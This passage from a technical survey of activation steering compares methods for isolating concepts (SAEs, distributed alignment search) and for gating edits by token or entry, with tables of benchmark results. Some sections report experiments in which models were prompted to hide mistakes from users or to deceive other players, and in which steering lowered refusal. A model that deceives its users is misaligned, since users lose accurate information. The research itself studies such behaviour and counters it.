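4. *Filter them.* Keep those that are relevant to the positive examples, have the effect that their description predicts, and don't duplicate another vector.

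In one experiment, the positive examples were answers to biomedical questions and the negative ones were answers to general instructions. The method found four usable vectors three quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. Hiramatsu and colleagues' judge labelled them cell signalling and gene regulation, medical treatment, research findings, and disease. The ordinary difference in means mixed these topics in a single vector.

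They then tested whether each vector has a consistent effect. They steered answers to 128 general instructions and had a judge name the most prominent new concept in each. The score is the average similarity between these names. For the biomedical data, it was 0.14 to 0.21 for the difference in means and 0.33 to 0.46 for the new vectors, depending on the model and layer. The new vectors also scored higher in three of four settings on a second data set, about safety. In the fourth, the difference in means already produced mostly a single topic.

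Hiramatsu and colleagues separately tested whether the steering vectors' effects are distinguishable. They converted each steered and unsteered answer into a vector with a text-embedding model and took the difference between the two. These differences were much more similar for the same steering vector on different prompts than for different steering vectors. The researchers claim only that the steering vectors affect the text differently, not that the vectors are at right angles to each other.

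Filtering explains some of this success. To measure how much, Hiramatsu and colleagues put 16 randomly chosen differences through the same naming and filtering steps in each setting. Only 13 vectors survived in total across the eight settings, compared with 36 from the SAEs, but the survivors beat the difference in means in five of the seven settings where any survived. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main axes of a set of vectors, gave consistency scores similar to those of the SAE, but the SAE captured finer detail. In one setting, using 128 features instead of 16 raised the number of usable vectors from 7 to 33 with the SAE, but only from 7 to 11 with singular value decomposition.

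A vector can have a consistent effect and still change other things. The judge named only the most prominent change in each answer, so smaller changes in tone or accuracy would not have affected the score. A vector that inserts cell signalling into every answer scores well even if the answers stop being relevant. The edits were also strong, at 0.6 to 1.2 times the average length of an activation, which is three to six times the relative strength that Raj used to compare layers. Some of the steered text was repetitive gibberish. Hiramatsu and colleagues did not test the model on auxiliary tasks. In a safety experiment, however, subtracting one of the parts from the original vector changed its effect as they had predicted, mainly at the earlier of two layers.

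The decomposition isn't unique either. A run with another random seed produced broadly similar topics but a different number of vectors, and nobody knows the true list of concepts to check them against.

An older method uses an SAE only to remove noise from the vector. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) describes how to keep only the features that best distinguish positive from negative examples and then recompute the vector. This raised the share of answers that showed the target concept, but the evaluation didn't measure side effects. The method should remove random variation between examples, but it can't be expected to remove an auxiliary concept that also distinguishes the two sets. If 90% of the positive examples and 30% of the negative ones are formal, a formality feature separates them well, so the method could keep it.

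### Training a subspace to change one attribute

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for the part of the activation that carries a concept by training on the desired behaviour. It uses the interchange edit

h′ = h + PPᵀ(s − h)

where the columns of P span the subspace to swap. DAS starts with random columns at right angles and adjusts them until the swap gives the right answers. The model's own weights stay fixed.

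In the RAVEL example that moves Paris to Japan, the swap should change the model's answer about the country but not the one about the language. The training loss can therefore be the sum of two parts:

loss = −log P(source's answer to a question about the target) − log P(base's original answer to a question about another attribute)

The second part penalises side effects directly, which projection doesn't do. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies this training to the language attribute in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions, out of the activation's 4,096, and used five training pairs about language for every pair about another attribute. That ratio is a choice about how much weight to give the target effect relative to side effects.

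DAS needs matched data, in which the researcher knows the right answer after each swap. Such data is easy to create for facts about cities but much harder for formality, because a question has many acceptable formal answers and therefore no single next word to train on.

DAS also assumes that the model keeps the concept in a linear subspace at the chosen place. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this with two-digit addition in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They hypothesized that the model stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry in "17 + 25", which is 1, with the carry from "30 + 47", which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. At the best layer, DAS gave the predicted answer 65% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 35% in Gemma-2-2B. The Gemma result is no better than chance. Either these models have no such variable or they store it in a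 form that a linear subspace can't capture.

### Results on city attributes

MIB also includes the cities from RAVEL, with their continent, country and language. Half of the test questions ask about the edited attribute, which should change, and half ask about another attribute, which shouldn't. An edit that changes nothing and an edit that changes everything therefore both score about 50%.

The table compares DAS with three other ways of choosing what to swap. A *mask* is a trained set of switches that selects which entries of the activation, or which SAE features, take the source's value. Each number is the percentage of correct answers at the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets.

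| Model and attribute | DAS | Mask over plain entries | Mask over SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 85 (75) | 71 (66) | 72 (64) | 62 (48) |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 67 (57) | 65 (53) | 56 (49) | 57 (49) |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 70 (62) | 58 (54) | 59 (53) | 56 (45) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 83 (75) | 80 (68) | 72 (64) | 62 (53) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 64 (58) | 59 (53) | 57 (50) | 53 (47) |
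| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 70 (63) | 64 (58) | 57 (55) | 57 (47) |

DAS was the best method in every row. A score slightly above 50% is weak evidence of selectivity, because swapping the whole activation can't be selective and still reached 53 to 62% at its best layer. DAS scored 10 to 23 points higher than that. But its 64% for country in Llama is far from clean separation. Even if every other attribute had stayed the same, the country would have changed correctly only 28% of the time, because (28 + 100)/2 = 64.

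Averaged over layers, SAE features scored lower than the activation's plain entries in all six rows. The comparison is fair to the SAEs in one respect, because both masks had the same kind of supervision, but the SAEs had learned their features from general text without labels.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares how well seven types of SAE separate attributes. It tested more than 200 trained SAEs on RAVEL by training a mask over their features. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries from coarse to fine, did best. The paper warns that moving a few important features can be enough to change an answer, even if the concept is spread over many more. It therefore adds tests that delete a concept's features and check whether probes for other concepts still work.

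Changes to SAE design since then have had limited effects on RAVEL scores. The SAE in *AdaptiveK* (2025) reached an isolation score of 0.65, while some other designs needed more than 1,000 active features to reach a similar overall score. The training penalty in *C²R* (2026) made SAEs less likely to split one concept over several features or to leave gaps in a general feature where a more specific one takes over, but the RAVEL score stayed about the same.

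### Labels, strength and evidence of selectivity

| Approach | Labels needed | Strength lost | Evidence of selectivity in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | examples with and without each concept | a share c² of the movement along t | mixed, and none guaranteed |
| Joint coordinates | examples with and without each concept | none from the change of coordinates | less interference between steered traits in Llama 2, mixed results in Qwen3 |
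| Difference-trained SAEs | pairs of texts, then names for the features | not measured | consistent effects, but poor selectivity where researchers measured it |
| DAS | matched prompts with the right answer after each swap | no fixed loss, but training trades target effect against side effects | direct tests on other attributes, with partial success |

Projection is the easiest method to try for separating formality from sentiment, and researchers can readily calculate in advance how much it will weaken the steering vector. A difference-trained SAE is more useful when the researcher doesn't yet know what else the formality vector contains. DAS is supported by the best evidence, but it protects only the attributes in its training pairs. For example, a subspace trained to change a city's country and keep its language could still change the model's answer about the city's population.

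## Restricting where and when the intervention acts

A steering vector that mixes formality with cheerfulness has no effect on inputs it isn't applied to. A company that wants formal answers only to legal questions can therefore keep the mixed vector and apply it only to those questions. Researchers have also restricted edits to certain tokens, certain entries of the activation, or the fine-tuning period.

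### A gate times a vector

A conditional intervention multiplies the steering vector by a gate:

h′ = h + α g(h) v

A detector computes the gate g(h) from the activation h. In the simplest version, the gate is 1 if the detector's score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The detector can be a probe, or the cosine between h and a direction typical of the inputs that need steering. That direction doesn't have to be v. In the example, the detector detects law and the vector adds formality.

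Suppose the edit lowers accuracy by 10 points whenever it is active, and the gate activates it on 5% of unrelated inputs. The average loss on unrelated inputs is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. If the gate also activates the edit on 90% of legal questions, about 90% of the target effect remains. Lowering the gate's threshold might activate the edit on 98% of legal questions but also on 20% of unrelated inputs, which would quadruple the average loss to 2 points.

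The average may not show which inputs lose accuracy. If the 5% of unrelated inputs are all questions about tax, accuracy on tax questions still drops by the full 10 points. The legal answers also become more cheerful, exactly as they would without a gate.

### Filtered, unfiltered and conditional steering

In SteeringSafety, Siu and colleagues compared their standard setting, which discards any edit that changes ordinary output too much, with two settings that drop this limit. The unfiltered setting, which has no other safeguard, usually had much larger side effects. The conditional setting, which follows the 2024 method CAST, adds a gate that compares the activation with a stored direction.

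Conditional steering reduced refusal as effectively as unfiltered steering in all three models, and its entanglement was closer to that of standard steering. For hallucination, it was generally more effective than both other settings, with only slightly more entanglement.

The gate worked poorly for bias. Siu and colleagues had set its threshold using Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and they think the questions about bias resemble these instructions too closely, which would make the gate fire too often. Steering against bias in this setting also made models much worse at detecting contradictions within a text.

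The entanglement score for refusal comes from prompts outside the target group. Few of these look like harmful requests, so the gate mostly stays closed on them, and the lower score doesn't mean that the vector became more selective. When a harmful request opens the gate, the model receives an unfiltered edit. A test of conditional steering should therefore also measure auxiliary concepts on inputs where the gate opens.

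### Setting the strength for each token

A gate can also take values between 0 and 1. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe a method of this kind, DSAS, which dates from December 2025. If T(h) is the activation after any ordinary steering edit, DSAS replaces h with

h′ = h + g(h) × (T(h) − h)

A gate of 0 leaves the token unchanged, and a gate of 1 applies the full edit. A gate is more flexible than a single α because the best strength varies from prompt to prompt.

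The gate is a logistic regression in each layer that estimates the probability that an activation comes from unwanted text. To reduce toxicity, the researchers trained it on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones. With so few examples and thousands of dimensions, a classifier can separate the two sets using chance differences alone, so they first reduced the activations to five dimensions. They also averaged the activations within each sentence, because nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic. When the gate is in use, the same classifier scores each token separately.

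The experiments combined DSAS with three steering methods: contrastive activation addition (CAA); ITI, which pushes activations across a classifier's boundary; and LinEAS, which trains a transformation of the activations. For each combination, the table gives the lowest percentage of toxic answers, on prompts designed to provoke them, that kept perplexity on Wikipedia within 5% of its original value and MMLU accuracy within 3%.

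| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons. At the same strength, a gated edit is slightly weaker than an ungated one, because the gate rarely equals 1. But the gate protects Wikipedia text and exam questions, so the researchers could raise the strength further before reaching the limits. CAST's gate, which is either open or closed, was less reliable. In Gemma, toxicity was 14.1% with CAST and 4.5% with ungated CAA.

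Both limits concern text on which the gate should stay nearly closed. To give some idea of what happens where it opens, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it two prompts. For a story about an old man in a forest, ungated CAA produced a passage about programming, while CAA with DSAS continued the story. For a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, CAA with DSAS avoided bananas but described the monkey as living in a text file. LinEAS with DSAS produced a more sensible passage about apples, a pear and oranges. These are single examples, but they fit the expectation that a gate protects unrelated prompts and does little to improve the quality of steered ones.

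DSAS also depends on its classifier. If the classifier can't distinguish toxic from harmless text, it gives every token a probability of about 0.5, and DSAS becomes equivalent to ordinary steering at half strength.

A per-token gate is also more likely to edit a harmless answer by mistake when the answer is long. If the gate fires on a random 5% of harmless tokens, a harmless answer of 200 tokens will contain about ten edited ones, and almost every answer of that length will contain at least one. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a gate that avoids this. The gate's value depends on how close the activation at the last prompt token is to stored examples of unwanted activations, and it stays the same for the whole answer. But this gate can't react if a harmless prompt leads to a toxic answer.

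### Steering only the dishonest tokens

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use the same direction to detect a concept and to change it. They trained a logistic regression to separate a model's honest answers from its dishonest ones. Let u be the classifier's direction, scaled to length one, and let m be the amount along u at which the classifier is undecided. Tokens with h·u of at least m stay as they are. For the rest, the researchers tried two edits:

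- *Steer-to-Target-Projection* (StTP) sets the amount along u to a fixed value s: h′ = h + (s − h·u)u
- *Steer-to-Mirror-Projection* (StMP) moves the activation in proportion to its distance from the boundary: h′ = h + 2α(m − h·u)u

With α = 1, StMP reflects the activation to the same distance on the other side. The next table compares both with uniform addition, for m = 0, s = 5 and an added vector of length 4.

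| Amount along u before | After uniform addition | After StTP | After StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

StTP treats the second and third tokens very differently although they are close together. StMP changes the second token only a little.

The main tests used Llama-3.3-70B with system prompts that told it to hide a mistake from a user or to be dismissive of someone in distress. A judge model scored honesty or compassion from 0 to 100. For each method, the researchers chose the layer and strength that scored highest while keeping the text coherent. They did not consider MMLU accuracy, which was 82.2% without steering, when choosing.

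| Method | Honesty score | MMLU points lost | Compassion score | MMLU points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Uniform addition | 75 | 13 | 78 | 7 |
| StTP | 77 | 16 | 75 | 4 |
| StMP | 62 | 3 | 71 | 0 |

Honesty steering with StTP reduced accuracy more than uniform addition did, even though StTP is selective. On Llama, the activations for ordinary text, such as exam questions, lie near or below the honesty boundary. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest answers, so its training data didn't determine where neutral text should fall. StTP therefore edits many neutral tokens and moves each one to s. At the chosen strength, s was 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer, where the standard deviation is that of averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens do. StMP has the same gate, but its edit is small for tokens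 just below the boundary. Including neutral text when fitting the boundary, as DSAS does with its control sentences, might reduce the problem.

StMP lost little accuracy for honesty, but its honesty score was also 13 points below that of uniform addition, so the two losses aren't directly comparable. That score came from the highest strength the researchers tried, so they didn't establish whether StMP could match the other methods, or how much accuracy it would lose if it did. The case for StMP is better for compassion, where it came within 7 points of uniform addition and lost almost no accuracy. On a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, it scored higher than uniform addition for compassion (78 against 71) and much lower for honesty (54 against 80).

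Restricting the edit to the tokens of the model's own answer weakened all three methods, and honesty on Llama reached only 38 to 42. The instruction to deceive is in the prompt, so the model has processed it before the edit begins.

Herbster and colleagues used an honesty vector to steer the impostors in *Among Us*, a game in which impostors must lie to win. The other side's share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. The researchers attribute this to honesty rather than to worse play, because they say neither method measurably harms the model's abilities. That argument is reasonable for StMP, but StTP had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points with the same vector.

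### Stopping once the concept is present

A gate can also check whether the target concept is already strong enough. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tried this while steering summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers with difference-in-means vectors. Without a gate, strong steering made the models invent facts that suited the target, such as happy events that were not in the article, and even stronger steering made the text repetitive.

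Their gate projects each new activation onto the line from the average negative example, at 0, to the average positive one, at 1. If the projection is above 1, the model already expresses the concept more strongly than a typical positive example, so the method skips that token. This limits how far repeated edits can push one answer, but unlike a detector for legal questions, it doesn't keep the edit away from unrelated inputs.

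In Gemma 3 4B, the gate reduced the damage to the text but weakened control in two of three tasks. For sentiment in news summaries, measured degradation fell by 0.05 and the effect on sentiment by 0.12, compared with ungated steering at a strength of 1. The effect varied by 0.3 between summaries, so the average is imprecise. For chats, degradation fell by 0.1 with no loss of effect on average. For the readability of scientific papers, degradation fell by 0.08 and the effect by 0.41.

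Braun and colleagues consider conditional steering strength a promising way to get a better compromise between target effect and damage. Their comparison doesn't settle this because it doesn't match gated and ungated steering on target effect, and ungated steering would also do less damage at a lower strength.

### Editing only some entries

Even when a gate is open for only one token, the edit usually changes every entry of that token's activation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add a gate for each entry. It has two parts:

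1. A fixed filter keeps only entries whose values differ reliably between wanted and unwanted examples.
2. A second check runs at every token. It fits one normal distribution to the entry's values in the wanted examples and another to its values in the unwanted ones, and steers the entry only if its current value is more probable under the second.

They added these gates to DSAS and CAST and compared toxicity under the same perplexity and MMLU limits as the DSAS experiments, but scored MMLU by the probability of the correct answer. Without steering, 6.52% of Gemma-3 4B's continuations were toxic. DSAS alone reduced this to 3.52%. Adding the fixed filter reduced it to 2.06%, adding the check at every token to 1.26%, and adding both to 0.48%. In Qwen-3 1.7B, the check at every token did better without the fixed filter (1.86%) than with it (2.32%). The check at every token beat the fixed filter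 in seven of eight combinations of model, method and task, so knowing whether an entry currently has an unwanted value was more useful than knowing that it can carry the concept.

But gating single entries can interfere with other protections. Suppose a researcher has made the formality vector v = (1, 1) orthogonal to the vector used to read sentiment, (1, −1). If the gate removes the second entry of v, the edit becomes (1, 0), whose dot product with (1, −1) is 1. This smaller edit changes sentiment, which the full vector did not. GAPS reduces the loss on general text, but its tests don't cover related behaviours such as sentiment.

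*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, July 2026) goes further and edits a few dozen entries in the whole model. These entries, which the paper calls neurons, are in the outputs of attention heads. To make a model perform a task such as translating a word into French, the method compares each neuron's average value in prompts with ten worked examples to its average in prompts with none. It estimates how much adding this difference would raise the score of the right answer, and starts with the neurons that have the largest estimates. An optimiser then repeatedly revises both the set of neurons and the size of each change.

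The revision matters because the neurons interact. Among the 16 neurons with the highest estimates for translation in Llama 3.2 3B, some lowered the score of the correct answer, and the best strength for one neuron could depend on the strength of another. In the same model, editing 64 neurons gave an average accuracy of 89% on six tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt, compared with 66% without the revision and 2% with no edit. Across three models and both kinds of task, editing 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those in the attention heads, gave average accuracies between 86% and 98%.

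A small set of neurons is easier to inspect than a dense vector, and Ernst and colleagues hope that targeting specific parts of the computation will avoid some entangled effects. Their main experiments measure how well an edit produces its target, but don't test whether unrelated abilities are preserved. Editing a few neurons may still affect many concepts, because the attention layer's output matrix turns a change in one neuron into a change across the whole residual stream.

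The neurons chosen for different concepts also overlap. Ernst and colleagues used 256 neurons for each of 150 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-9B, and 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of these edits. On average, then, at least a quarter of the neurons in each edit are shared with most of the other edits. The researchers suggest that these shared neurons support a general process for expressing concepts in text. Concepts with similar sets of neurons also tended to be related in meaning, so the choice of the remaining neurons does carry information about the concept.

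### Steering during training

*Preventative steering* applies the edit during fine-tuning instead of during use. When a data set is likely to teach a model an unwanted trait, the researcher adds the vector *for* that trait to the activations during training. The vector already shifts the activations in the direction that would help the model fit the data, so the weights have to change less in that direction. The researcher removes the vector after training.

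*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes a test in which Qwen2.5-7B learned 1,000 facts about events after its original training. The worry was that learning unfamiliar statements would also make the model more likely to invent them. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. The researchers then found the strength at which each kind of steering returned hallucination to its original level, so that they could compare the methods at the same level of hallucination.

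| Method | Strength needed | Accuracy on new facts | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 93% | – |
| Steering during use | 2.0 | 37% | much lower |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% | preserved |

The model may process recently learned facts much as it processes invented ones. A vector that suppresses invention would then also suppress recall, which would explain the large loss with ordinary steering. Preventative steering reduced the loss from 56 points to 14.

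The researchers also applied the method to medical data that doesn't teach bad traits. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, while sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero, below the level of the model trained without steering. However, MMLU is a limited check, and the experiments cover only one 7-billion-parameter model.

Users can't switch off preventative steering or adjust its strength, as they can with an activation intervention, because its effect is in the weights. The developer also has to know which trait to guard against before training begins.
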